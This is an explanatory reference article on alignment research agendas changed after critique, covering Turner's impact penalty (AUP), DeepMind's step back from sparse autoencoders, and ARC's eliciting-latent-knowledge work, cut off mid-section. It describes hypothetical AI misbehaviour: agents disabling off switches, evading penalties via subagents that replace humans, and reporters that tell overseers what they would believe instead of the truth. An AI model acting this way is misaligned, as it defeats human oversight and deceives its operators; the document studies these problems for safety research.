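# AI alignment research agendas revised or abandoned after outside critique

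## What counts as a change of agenda after outside critique?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any available for experiments, so researchers often have to judge a proposal by argument. One person describes a way to keep a future system safe, and others look for a case in which it would fail. Sometimes the person who made the proposal then revises or abandons it.

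Three changes of this kind are well documented. In 2018 Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, began work on impact measures, which are penalties in an AI agent's objective that discourage large side effects. His version, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. By 2019 other researchers were publicly doubting that this would help with the core problems of alignment. Turner continued until 2022 and then moved to other subjects. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, offered prizes for solutions to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. By the end of the year ARC had turned to heuristic arguments, which are formal but defeasible explanations that estimate a quantity by assuming independence until someone points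 out a correlation. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team stepped back from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The team had put a great deal of work into SAEs, but a much simpler tool had done better at spotting harmful requests.

Outsiders commented in all three cases, but they seem to have had less influence than the order of events suggests. ARC had already considered most of what the public sent in. The DeepMind team's own experiment had disappointing results, and some of the outside work that reinforced them came from a project two team members had co-authored. Turner continued for about three years after the objections, and by the time he stopped, language models had displaced the kind of agent he had designed his penalty for.

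### Agendas, methods and claims

A research agenda is a sustained line of work joined by a shared account of how it would help make AI systems safe. That account distinguishes an agenda from a method, which is a tool, and from a claim, which is a statement that evidence could overturn. For example, training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a method, and the statement that its features match the concepts a model actually uses is a claim. The agenda rested on the larger hope that a readable inventory of a model's concepts would let people detect deception by examining the model's internals.

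Two people can use the same method while pursuing different agendas. Sam Marks, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), made this point about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the comments under DeepMind's announcement. He had come to think that many colleagues valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's workings. He had only treated them as a clustering technique with some link to the model's mechanisms. Bad results for SAEs therefore gave those colleagues a strong reason to change course and him a much weaker one.

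The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a catalogue of the field, draws a similar line. Most of its entries include a "theory of change", a short account of how the work is supposed to lead to safer systems. It labels one entry, the routine improvement of a model by adjusting its outputs, "Non-agenda", even though it lists more than 1,000 full-time workers for it. It describes the search for odd behaviour in existing models as "Not an agenda, an input".

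ARC's case is harder to classify because the problem stayed the same while the approach changed. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC writes that it is "no longer pursuing" most of the approaches in its original ELK report. Yet when it released its paper on heuristic arguments, it described the topic as central to its approach to ELK. This counts as a change of agenda because ARC's account of how the work would help had changed, even though its goal had not. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says that much of what ARC now regards as central appears neither in the earlier overview nor in a published critique of the agenda, so a critic can still be writing against a position that researchers have already left.

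### Four outcomes

In the mildest cases, researchers withdraw or weaken a claim and continue their work. Marks and his colleagues, for example, developed SHIFT, a technique to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting a person's profession from a short biography. A human looks through sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and removes those that track gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones, but he still stood by the conceptual case for the approach.

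Narrowing is a larger change, in which researchers keep an idea but claim fewer uses for it. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues grant that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but defend them as tools for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. This is a weaker claim than that SAEs can provide a complete inventory of concepts, and the negative results published so far mostly do not undermine it.

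Deprioritising an agenda means moving most effort elsewhere without declaring the idea wrong. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They said they would keep SAEs in their toolkit and could imagine returning to the research if someone made real progress on the core defects or if they found a direction that was both important and tractable. Meanwhile, they planned to study other things, including models that researchers deliberately build to be deceptive.

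An agenda is abandoned when both the work and the rationale that unified it are given up. ARC's remark about approaches it no longer pursues comes close to describing abandonment, but it covers particular routes to ELK, not ELK itself. When a researcher stops publishing on a topic, "deprioritised" is the safer word unless they have said the idea was mistaken or there is some other sign that they have given up on it.

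Each outcome applies to particular people, not to an idea, because one group can abandon an agenda in the same month that another adopts it. The DeepMind team, for example, spoke for itself. It speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but it also listed SAE projects it would be glad to see others take up.

### How far outside is outside?

An outside critique is an argument, review or experiment against an agenda by people who do not run it. Evidence or reasoning from the people who run it is an internal result. It is not always clear which group a critic belongs to.

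The critics closest to an agenda are the researchers who work on it. In 2019 Turner invited objections on the forum LessWrong in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, and one of the longest lists came from a researcher who worked on impact measures herself. Her worries appear alongside those of outsiders but are better read as an internal result. Colleagues in the same organisation who work on something else are one step further out. They hear about problems early, often before anything is published, and they may have their own reasons to want the agenda's staff or computing time.

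Most of the critics in this history are co-authors, former students or acquaintances from the same small community. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported negative results that the DeepMind team cited as parallel work. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also signed DeepMind's announcement. According to a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Nanda supervised the project in MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. The study can fairly be called external, since its lead authors were not running DeepMind's agenda, but these ties make it hard to call independent.

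ARC's contest also shows this closeness. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another in the first round, is now ARC's vice-president of research. ARC would also have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

The most distant critics are researchers with no tie to the people behind the agenda, such as a university group that downloads a public model and tests a published method on it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies increasingly do safety research themselves, whereas universities once did much of the basic research on machine learning. Researchers outside these companies are therefore at a disadvantage and may be unable to run the decisive experiment.

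Researchers are more likely to listen to a critic who is close to them. But such a critic is also more likely to have reached the same doubts as the researchers in the same conversations, which makes the criticism's influence harder to trace. A stranger's objection is easier to trace through the documents, as long as someone answered it.

### How criticism arrives

Forum comments are the most common channel for outside critique in this history. Alignment researchers post work in progress on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, and readers object in the comments, sometimes at the length of a paper. Researchers can take these objections seriously. In reply to a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC's side called it "probably the best critique" of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began. Plenty of criticism is never posted publicly. Marks admitted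 that he had left his views on how to choose good tests "in cranky google doc comments and slack messages".

Prize contests can attract a lot of outside criticism, but in ARC's contest the outsiders mainly proposed ideas and ARC mainly criticised them. The public submitted algorithms, ARC tried to break them, and proposals that survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far won prizes. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Several entries contained counterexamples or tricks that were new to ARC, but it judged that most explored approaches it had also considered. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, sought criticism more directly by paying for arguments against its own views on AI. First prizes were worth $50,000 each, and a separate award of $75,000 went to the Forecasting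 Research Institute for a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Such entries address a funder's beliefs and would affect a research agenda only later, through grants.

In a commissioned review, a funder or the organisation itself asks specialists to judge a body of work. Unlike forum commenters, these reviewers have a duty to read the work closely. But they answer the client's questions, which may not be the ones that matter most for the agenda.

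Funders' notes are a less obvious source of outside critique. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a round-up of grants with the reasoning behind each, records $30,000 for Turner. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the note, admired Turner for studying the mathematics in public, asking for feedback early and producing new ideas quickly. But he thought the ideas themselves were "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems, and said several researchers he had spoken to agreed. He asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of the process and not of the direction, and said he would probably not have recommended it without the approval of other researchers he trusted. Turner soon responded to the note by asking for objections on LessWrong, so the same doubt came up in both places.

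Independent experiments carry the most weight when they include a fair baseline, a simpler method to compare with the new one. For SAEs the usual baseline is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. An experiment can settle a claim in a way that a forum thread cannot, but people who accept the same results still disagree about what the claim meant for the agenda.

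### Four tests for a cause

It is easy to establish that a change followed a critique, but this proves little about whether the critique contributed to the change. Four questions can help decide that. They were written for this reference and are not an established method.

1. Did the critique come before the change?
2. What did the researchers say about their reasons at the time?
3. Do those reasons match the critic's?
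4. Did other people who met the same critique change too?

Only the question about order can rule out a cause entirely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features, in which three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features. This result matters a good deal for whether DeepMind was right to step back in 2025, but it can't explain the decision because it was published afterward.

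Statements from the time deserve more trust than later recollections, but they can still mix several people's reasons. Smith and colleagues were unusually explicit in writing that their own results were "not enough to pivot on their own" and in naming outside studies that had helped to persuade them. In the discussion with Marks, a member of the team added that colleagues disagreed about how much weight their main experiment should carry. Members of a group can agree on a decision for different reasons, and an announcement will at best combine those reasons into one account.

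A shared reason is stronger evidence that a critique led researchers to change course when the reason is specific. If a critic constructs an unusual counterexample and the researchers cite the same one when they stop, the link is hard to doubt. If both say only that the problem is difficult, the match is almost no evidence. In ARC's contest, many people who had not worked together arrived at similar proposals. A critic and a researcher may likewise agree just because both noticed something easy to see.

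Comparing a team with other people who saw the same critique helps show whether the critique was enough to produce the change. In the SAE case it was not. Marks had the same findings as the DeepMind team, but thought that several of them counted more against interpretability in general than against SAEs in particular. Peng and colleagues accepted a run of negative results and responded by narrowing their case for SAEs. Something besides the evidence must account for the difference, perhaps what each group had originally hoped for.

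An invented example shows how the questions work together. Suppose a small group trains models to flag their own mistakes. In March a professor posts an essay arguing that a model able to hide a mistake could also hide the flag. In June the group runs a trial and finds that a second model can check the first one's work at a tenth of the cost. In September it drops the project, and its announcement discusses only cost. A rival group with cheaper computing reads the same essay and continues the same kind of work. On this evidence the critique did not cause the change, although it came first and may have been correct.

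If somebody in the group had proposed the June trial because the essay worried them, the professor would deserve some of the credit, even though the cost decided the matter. The announcement would read the same either way, so only a record from the time, such as a meeting note or a line of thanks, could show whether this had happened.

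## Why did the leading researchers on impact measures leave the subject?

A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to penalize breaking a vase in its path. A robot that learns only from that reward has no reason to avoid the vase, and the designer can't list every other object it should leave alone. Researchers call such unnecessary damage a side effect. They hoped that an impact measure, a single general penalty, could discourage all side effects. The agent might still pursue a badly specified goal, but it would do limited harm, and its designers would have time to correct the goal.

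Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 why impact measures might matter for advanced AI. Many of the catastrophes people fear are side effects. In a well-known thought experiment, for example, a machine turns the Earth into paperclips because its makers asked for paperclips. Human values are complicated and hard to specify, but a general rule against large effects might be simple. She described the research as a minimal kind of alignment, in which the agent may not do exactly what people want but at least avoids disaster.

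### Counting lost options

An impact penalty needs a reference state to compare the world with and a measure of how far the agent has moved the world from that state. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) used gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares, to show that a poor choice of either can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

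The obvious baseline for measuring an agent's impact is the state in which it started. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The sushi can't be recovered once the customer eats it, so an agent penalized for lost possibilities has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Agents without the penalty mostly left the dish alone.

Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted removes this incentive but can create another. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so after rescuing it the agent keeps being penalized for the difference and has a reason to put it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues got better results by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is then penalized only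 once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it.

The measure of distance matters just as much. A simple one asks whether the agent could still get back to the reference state, but this treats all irreversible acts alike, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability, the alternative that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, adds up the states that have become harder to reach:

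d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the reference state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. reach(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, falls as the number of steps to x grows, and is 0 if the agent can't get there. Taking the maximum with 0 means only losses of reachability count. In the simplest version, which ignores the number of steps, an action that makes 3 out of 10 states permanently unreachable gets a penalty of 0.3.

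A third gridworld shows the advantage of relative reachability over a plain test of reversibility. A box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Neither route allows a return to the exact starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so the reversibility test gives both the same result. Relative reachability distinguishes them because a box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

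The method's inventors themselves described some of its limits. It had to compute whether each state could be reached from every other, which is impractical outside gridworlds, and it needed a simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing can also be harmful. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the method wouldn't penalize an agent at the wheel for spilling it.

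### Turner's penalty

Turner started from a different idea of what impact is. A bomb matters, he later explained, because it ruins people's lives, and the same bomb in an empty desert would hardly count. He therefore measured the change in what an agent is able to achieve and not the change in the world itself. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, expressed the idea in three lines:

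penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The agent is in state s and considers action a, while ∅ stands for doing nothing. R is the reward for the task. The designer also supplies a set of auxiliary goals, numbered by i, which need not relate to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect on goal i by taking action a and then pursuing only that goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. Each term in the penalty measures how much the action changes the reward the agent could collect on one goal. Dividing by the scale removes the effect of the arbitrary units in which the designer wrote the goals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task reward.

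In this example, a crate stands between the agent and an exit. The table uses invented numbers to show the agent's prospects on three auxiliary goals after each of three actions.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push crate into corner | Push crate aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate in the middle of the room | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Crate on the doormat | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Agent in the north-west square | 12 | 11 | 11 |

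The scale is 10 + 8 + 12 = 30. Pushing the crate into the corner changes the three prospects by 10, 8 and 1, a penalty of 19. Pushing it aside changes each by 1, a penalty of 3. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the weighted penalty is 0.67 × 19/30, or about 0.42, for pushing the crate into the corner and about 0.07 for pushing it aside.

Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, but it also ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. That last step therefore incurs the full penalty of 0.67. Ignoring small penalties along the way, the corner route is worth 1 − 0.67 − 0.42 = −0.09 and the detour is worth 1 − 0.67 − 0.07 = 0.26. Staying put is worth 0. The agent therefore takes the detour, and if something blocked the detour, it would stay put.

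The agent's behavior depends heavily on λ. If λ is above 1, the penalty for ending the episode exceeds the reward for the task, so the agent never finishes. With λ at 0.01, the penalty for the corner is only about 0.005 larger than the penalty for the detour. If the detour takes two extra steps and each step of delay reduces the final reward by 0.4%, the detour loses about 0.008 in reward, which is more than the extra penalty it avoids, so the agent still wedges the crate in the corner.

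In the table, pushing the crate aside brings it closer to the doormat, and the agent is penalised for this improvement too. Turner and colleagues penalised gains because an agent might disable its off switch when its operators are about to use it. Doing so would improve its chances of achieving nearly every goal, and a penalty that counted only losses would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues saw a drawback in this, because an agent penalised for every gain in ability may also avoid making useful changes.

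Turner and his co-authors tested AUP on five gridworlds, including one with a crate and one with an off-switch. They drew the auxiliary goals at random, 30 at a time by default, and found that as few as five were enough to make the agent cautious with the crate. This was surprising because the random goals contained no information about what the designers cared about. Their explanation was that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to achieve the intended one.

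The simplest version of the agent failed the off-switch test. Its penalty compared acting with waiting for a single step, but shutdown came a step later, so the penalty missed most of the benefit of disabling the switch. In the paper's worked example, the penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with being off would have given 250 at the discount rate used. To address this, the researchers had the agent simulate several steps of inaction before making the comparison.

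### A larger test

A gridworld with a few dozen states is much simpler than a factory. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley presented a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to the number of live cells around them. They wrote that AUP and relative reachability would need more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied a version of AUP with only one auxiliary goal to SafeLife.

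The agent moved around a large grid and earned rewards for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. It also passed fragile green patterns that had no effect on its reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells' positions at the end of an episode differed from what they would have been without the agent.

The researchers let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it observed into a single number, which became the reward for the auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could do on this goal from each position. The agent then trained on its task with the AUP penalty for the remaining 3.9 million steps, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

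Turner and his co-authors compared AUP with two standard learning algorithms that had no penalty, with a version of AUP that used a cruder auxiliary goal, and with a naive penalty that counted changed cells. The table compares AUP with PPO, one of the two standard algorithms.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
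| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

These results are good but uneven. On the task of removing red cells, the naive penalty prevented far more damage than AUP but earned less reward. The naive penalty failed when yellow cells appeared at random, because the agent was penalized for changes it hadn't made. The agent wandered and usually earned nothing, while AUP did well.

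The study had weaknesses as a test of safety. The researchers evaluated each agent on the levels it had trained on. In a further experiment, side effects tended to grow as the researchers added levels. When they raised the final value of λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. To their surprise, adding auxiliary goals didn't help as it had in the gridworlds.

AUP had worked in a setting with billions of states, so a failed experiment can't explain why its inventor gave it up. The disagreement was about whether success in such settings was any evidence that AUP would work on a powerful system in the real world.

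### Can a machine measure impact without knowing what people value?

The first objections appeared in 2018, in the comments on the post where Turner introduced AUP. Many more followed in April 2019, when Habryka's grant note prompted Turner to ask LessWrong readers why they were pessimistic about impact measures. He suggested they might think that nobody could measure impact properly, or that even a perfect measure would be of little use. He promised to ask questions and not to argue back.

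Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher at Berkeley, thought that almost everything has an enormous impact by a purely physical measure. Any computer that does something important gives off heat, which moves air molecules, which changes the weather. People then do things at different times, meet other people and have different children. He argued that to ignore changes that don't matter to people, a designer would need a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. Obtaining that description might take as much human input as teaching the machine human values directly, which would make the impact measure redundant.

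AUP already contained part of an answer, since it ignores the positions of molecules as such and counts only changes in what the agent can achieve. But Krakovna replied with a list of her own doubts and pointed out that this moves the problem into the choice of auxiliary goals. If a designer draws goals at random from everything that could happen in the physical world, most will be about arrangements of air molecules, and the agent will protect those arrangements.

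She called this the problem of irrelevant factors and put it at the top of her list. One partial remedy was to limit what the agent can perceive, so that states with different arrangements of molecules look the same to it, as they do to people. But people also fail to perceive some things that matter a great deal to them, such as poisonous gas.

Krakovna's next worry was butterfly effects. Taking a different route to work may change who is born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. People hold one another responsible only for effects they could easily have predicted. If an agent's impact penalty made the same exception, the agent would have a reason to cause large changes through unpredictable chains of events. The easiest solution she could see was to restrict the agent's ability to predict the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful. Another commenter argued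 that a true measure of impact would have to follow consequences forever. Someone might hit their head on a vase that the agent left intact, and whether that is a disaster depends on what the person would have done with their life.

The last item on her list was that the world is chaotic. Every action, including doing nothing, leads to exact states that would never have occurred otherwise, so no agent can keep the same states within reach. This worried her less because an agent can still preserve options described more broadly, such as having an unbroken vase, if someone has chosen the right options to preserve.

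Krakovna replied to Filan's line of argument that a measure could depend on human values, as long as it was easier to build than a complete account of them. She cited a method that infers what people care about from the state of a room before the agent acts. If a vase is still standing in a busy room, for example, people have probably been walking around it. She proposed testing impact measures in larger environments, such as Atari games, to find out whether these difficulties were fatal.

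The SafeLife experiments met that request, but they couldn't show whether an agent would pick out the effects that people care about, because nothing in SafeLife corresponds to the heat and moving air that troubled Filan. Every cell is part of the task, part of a pattern that might be worth protecting, or part of a fairly simple background.

### Would a cautious agent be useful?

Others granted that a measure might work but questioned how useful it would be. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, observed that AUP seemed to aim only at preventing catastrophes, not ordinary harm. An agent whose safety depended on AUP might still do a lot of lesser damage, so it would be unsuitable for inventing a better gadget or advancing someone's career. People would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of a much larger disaster, where smaller losses might be worth accepting.

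Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought that impact measures had three conflicting aims: to be objective, meaning independent of human values; to be safe, meaning that they rule out every catastrophic plan; and to leave the agent able to do something useful. He argued that researchers had concentrated on the first two and would eventually discover how much usefulness they had given up.

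Shah had made the same point when Turner first presented AUP. Turner's post listed many properties that a good measure should have, and Shah noted that a penalty too high for any action to be worthwhile would satisfy all but one of them. AUP's defenders could answer that a designer can start with a very high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent begins to do useful work. Krakovna described this procedure on the podcast but called it ad hoc, because it depends on a wide enough range of values at which the agent is both useful and safe. If the range is too narrow, a single reduction in λ might skip it.

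The LessWrong user Vaniver asked whether the work divided alignment into smaller problems, which helps only if someone can solve the parts separately. He expected that a finished solution to alignment might well include an impact measure, but he didn't think building one first would bring the solution any closer. He had more hope that the work would show how the difficulties fit together. He had learned from relative reachability, for instance, how much human judgement must go into describing the world before statistics about its states mean anything.

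Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written an earlier paper on low-impact AI, raised a different kind of objection in 2018, that an agent might get round the penalty by building another agent. In his example, the auxiliary goals concern only human behaviour and the number of paperclips. The agent can either switch off its own sensors for an hour or release a subagent that kills all humans and replaces them with robots. Measured by the goals about human behaviour, the replacement changes nothing, because the robots behave just as the humans would have.

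Such examples work because AUP measures what the agent itself can achieve. The penalty can stay small even if a subagent gains enormous power, as long as the first agent's own prospects don't change. Turner's 2018 version took its auxiliary goals from a vast set of possible goals, which makes Armstrong's particular example harder to reproduce. But it had the opposite problem of including irrelevant goals, so choosing the goals remained the central difficulty.

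The discussion also changed some critics' minds. In LessWrong's later review of the best posts of 2018, one reader wrote that Turner had taken impact measures far beyond what they had thought possible, and that this had made them less confident in their own opinions about alignment. Turner thus had some reason to think that sceptics underestimated the approach.

### From restraining AI to understanding it

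Turner also had doubts. Before he posted his question in 2019, he gave himself five minutes to list every reason for pessimism he could think of. Around 2020, near the end of a long series of posts explaining AUP from the beginning, he returned to some of these reasons and wrote that he was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI.

One reason he left was that penalties make systems slower to train and less capable, so companies under competitive pressure would be tempted to leave them out. Another was that if the world knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, everyone would have to keep using penalties until a better solution arrived, and the first person to weaken the penalty too much could cause a disaster. Limits on individual systems also wouldn't necessarily stop many systems together from gradually making the world worse. These reasons had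 little to do with air molecules.

Turner kept working on AUP because he thought the research made people less confused, and no longer chiefly because he expected anyone to build it into a powerful machine. He had therefore narrowed his claims for impact measures long before he left the subject. Asking why an agent might evade a penalty had led him to study why so many different goals give an agent a reason to seek power. He began working out a mathematical theory of this in autumn 2019, and it later took up much of his doctorate.

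Critics deserve some credit for this change. Habryka's note led Turner to ask for objections, which led him to write down the concerns he later repeated. But those concerns were his own, and they differ from the ones that Filan, Dai and Shah pressed. Vaniver thought the research was more useful for understanding than for control, which is much closer to the position Turner reached, but the two men may have noticed the same thing independently.

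Krakovna's change of view is easier to connect with a particular critic. When Filan interviewed her for AXRP in 2021, she said that an impact measure probably could not be both useful and independent of human values, and credited Shah with pointing this out. She still saw some advantage in a measure that incorporated human preferences, because people might find a machine's reward easier to understand if one part of it dealt only with avoiding harm.

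She had also found a fault in one of her earlier conclusions. The 2018 paper favoured comparing each action with a single step of inaction, and AUP used the same comparison. But if an agent opens the front door to go shopping, doing nothing then means leaving the door open, so the agent is penalised for closing it behind itself. The rule that stopped the agent from returning a rescued vase to the conveyor belt also discourages it from undoing its own side effects.

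Krakovna no longer thought the stepwise comparison was a good idea, but every alternative she knew had drawbacks too, and she acknowledged that there might be no elegant answer. She came to this view through her own efforts to put the theory on firmer foundations. By then she was most excited about the conceptual work, which she thought would be valuable even if nobody ever used an impact measure in an advanced system.

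### Leaving the subject

Turner finished his doctorate in 2022 with a dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that still included the SafeLife experiments. In a review of his doctoral years published soon afterwards, he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", though he was still pleased that preserving an agent's ability to achieve one random goal could make it cautious. He wished he had stopped working on both impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

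Krakovna replied that she agreed impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from helping people think more clearly, and that she had moved on as well. She disagreed about power-seeking. She wrote that Turner's theorems might help someone design systems without tendencies to seek power, and that she often gave his paper to machine-learning researchers who doubted the danger was real.

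Turner attributed his change of mind mainly to an encounter early in 2022 with another researcher, Quintin Pope. Pope asked why neuroscientists don't "wirehead" themselves by stimulating the reward centres of their own brains, although they know roughly how. If people come to care about other things despite having this shortcut, researchers might learn something about training AI from how human values form. Turner estimated a chance of about 5% that this was a direct and fairly short path to solving alignment, and he considered that high enough to act on. He and Pope developed the idea under the name "shard theory".

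His new enthusiasm made him gloomier about older proposals, including AUP. This seemed odd to him, because the new view didn't seem to include any specific objection to them. He suspected that while he had no better idea, he had held on to the thought that existing approaches might work, and that his new hope made it easier to admit how little he had expected from them.

When Turner explained his departure, he didn't say that Shah's three aims had proved incompatible or that he had failed to solve the subagent problem. His account fits poorly with the idea that critics identified a flaw and he eventually accepted it, although the objections came first, by about three years for the 2019 thread and four for Shah's and Armstrong's earliest comments.

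The arguments of 2019 may still have had a delayed effect. Turner wrote that he had "implicitly" clung to hope, and those arguments may have been part of what he was trying not to face. He also recalled that Filan advised him that summer to map out the whole alignment problem and how its parts fit together. Turner put it off because he didn't feel ready. In 2022 he called this a rationalisation and said he should have done it anyway.

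Criticism may even have helped to keep Turner working on impact measures. He said he had been preoccupied with winning arguments and afraid that someone would tear one of his posts apart. Proving theorems about a well-defined problem felt safer and more satisfying than asking whether it was the right problem. A researcher who felt this way could easily respond to objections by making the same work more rigorous.

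Turner may have made the formal break when he did because he was finishing his doctorate. He dates the end of his work on both low-impact AI and power-seeking to June 2022, the month of his dissertation, and a doctoral student who has published several papers on a topic has good reason to finish the thesis before changing direction. Pope's ideas explain what Turner moved to. Finishing the doctorate doesn't explain his harsh verdict on AUP, which he could have left behind without calling it pointless.

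The evidence on Krakovna is thinner. In her 2022 reply, she gave no detailed reason for moving on. The interview a year earlier suggests that she had accepted Shah's argument and had independently found problems with the stepwise comparison. Outside critique probably influenced her more than it did Turner, but she had listed most of the difficulties herself in 2019 and kept working on the subject, so the arguments alone weren't enough to make her stop.

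### The part played by language models

In October 2024, Turner gave another reason why impact measures had come to seem less important. In 2018 he had expected advanced AI to come from robots and from agents that learn by trial and error in simulated games. Instead, the leading systems learned from human language and picked up human concepts in the process. He thought a robot controlled by such a system might break a vase through clumsiness, but it would be unlikely to smash the vase to finish sooner after understanding that its owner wanted a clean room.

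This is a good explanation of why so few people returned to the original problem. It is a weaker explanation of why Turner left, because he gave it more than two years after leaving, and his account from 2022 doesn't mention it. Language models also don't resolve every worry behind impact measures, since a system can understand what people want and still take drastic steps they would have forbidden.

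By 2024, Turner thought that work on impact measures had been mistaken to treat the reward as the agent's goal. On that assumption, subtracting a penalty from the reward would produce an agent that aimed to have little impact. He now believed that rewards shape a system's habits during training, and that the trained system may end up pursuing something quite different from the reward. Nobody who answered his 2019 question had raised this objection, which came out of the line of thought he had begun with Pope.

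He hadn't entirely given up on AUP, however. He wrote that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI, but that training with a similar penalty might one day get language-model agents to check with their users before doing anything drastic, unless simply asking them to check turned out to be enough. Overman and Bayati (2026) have since adapted the AUP penalty to help weaker AI systems supervise stronger language-model agents, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*.

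## Why did the Alignment Research Center turn to heuristic arguments?

An impact penalty is meant to limit what a powerful AI system does, whereas the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to find out what such a system knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a diamond.

The diamond's owner keeps it in a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and the predicted footage might look just as good for one that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake as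 for one that stops the thief.

To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the object on the pedestal will be a fake. Nobody sees this information, because the predictor outputs only video. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the system to answer a simple question, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, based on the information it has. The owner could install more cameras instead, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on that, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

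### The translator and the simulator

The obvious approach is to attach a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions. People train the reporter on easy cases, where they can supply the right answers because a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will still answer honestly in hard cases.

Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the relevant part of the predictor's picture of the world and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in the room, the direct translator checks the points just above the pedestal for a diamond. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

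The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person watching the footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes |

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Neither reporter makes errors on the examples in the first two rows, so training on them does not favour the translator over the simulator. Adding examples like the third row would make the problem worse, because people would label them "yes" and training would penalise the honest answer. Even occasional labelling mistakes in the easy cases favour the simulator, because it copies them.

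Christiano and colleagues rejected the approach because it wasn't obvious which reporter training would produce. Their argument doesn't prove that training would produce a human simulator.

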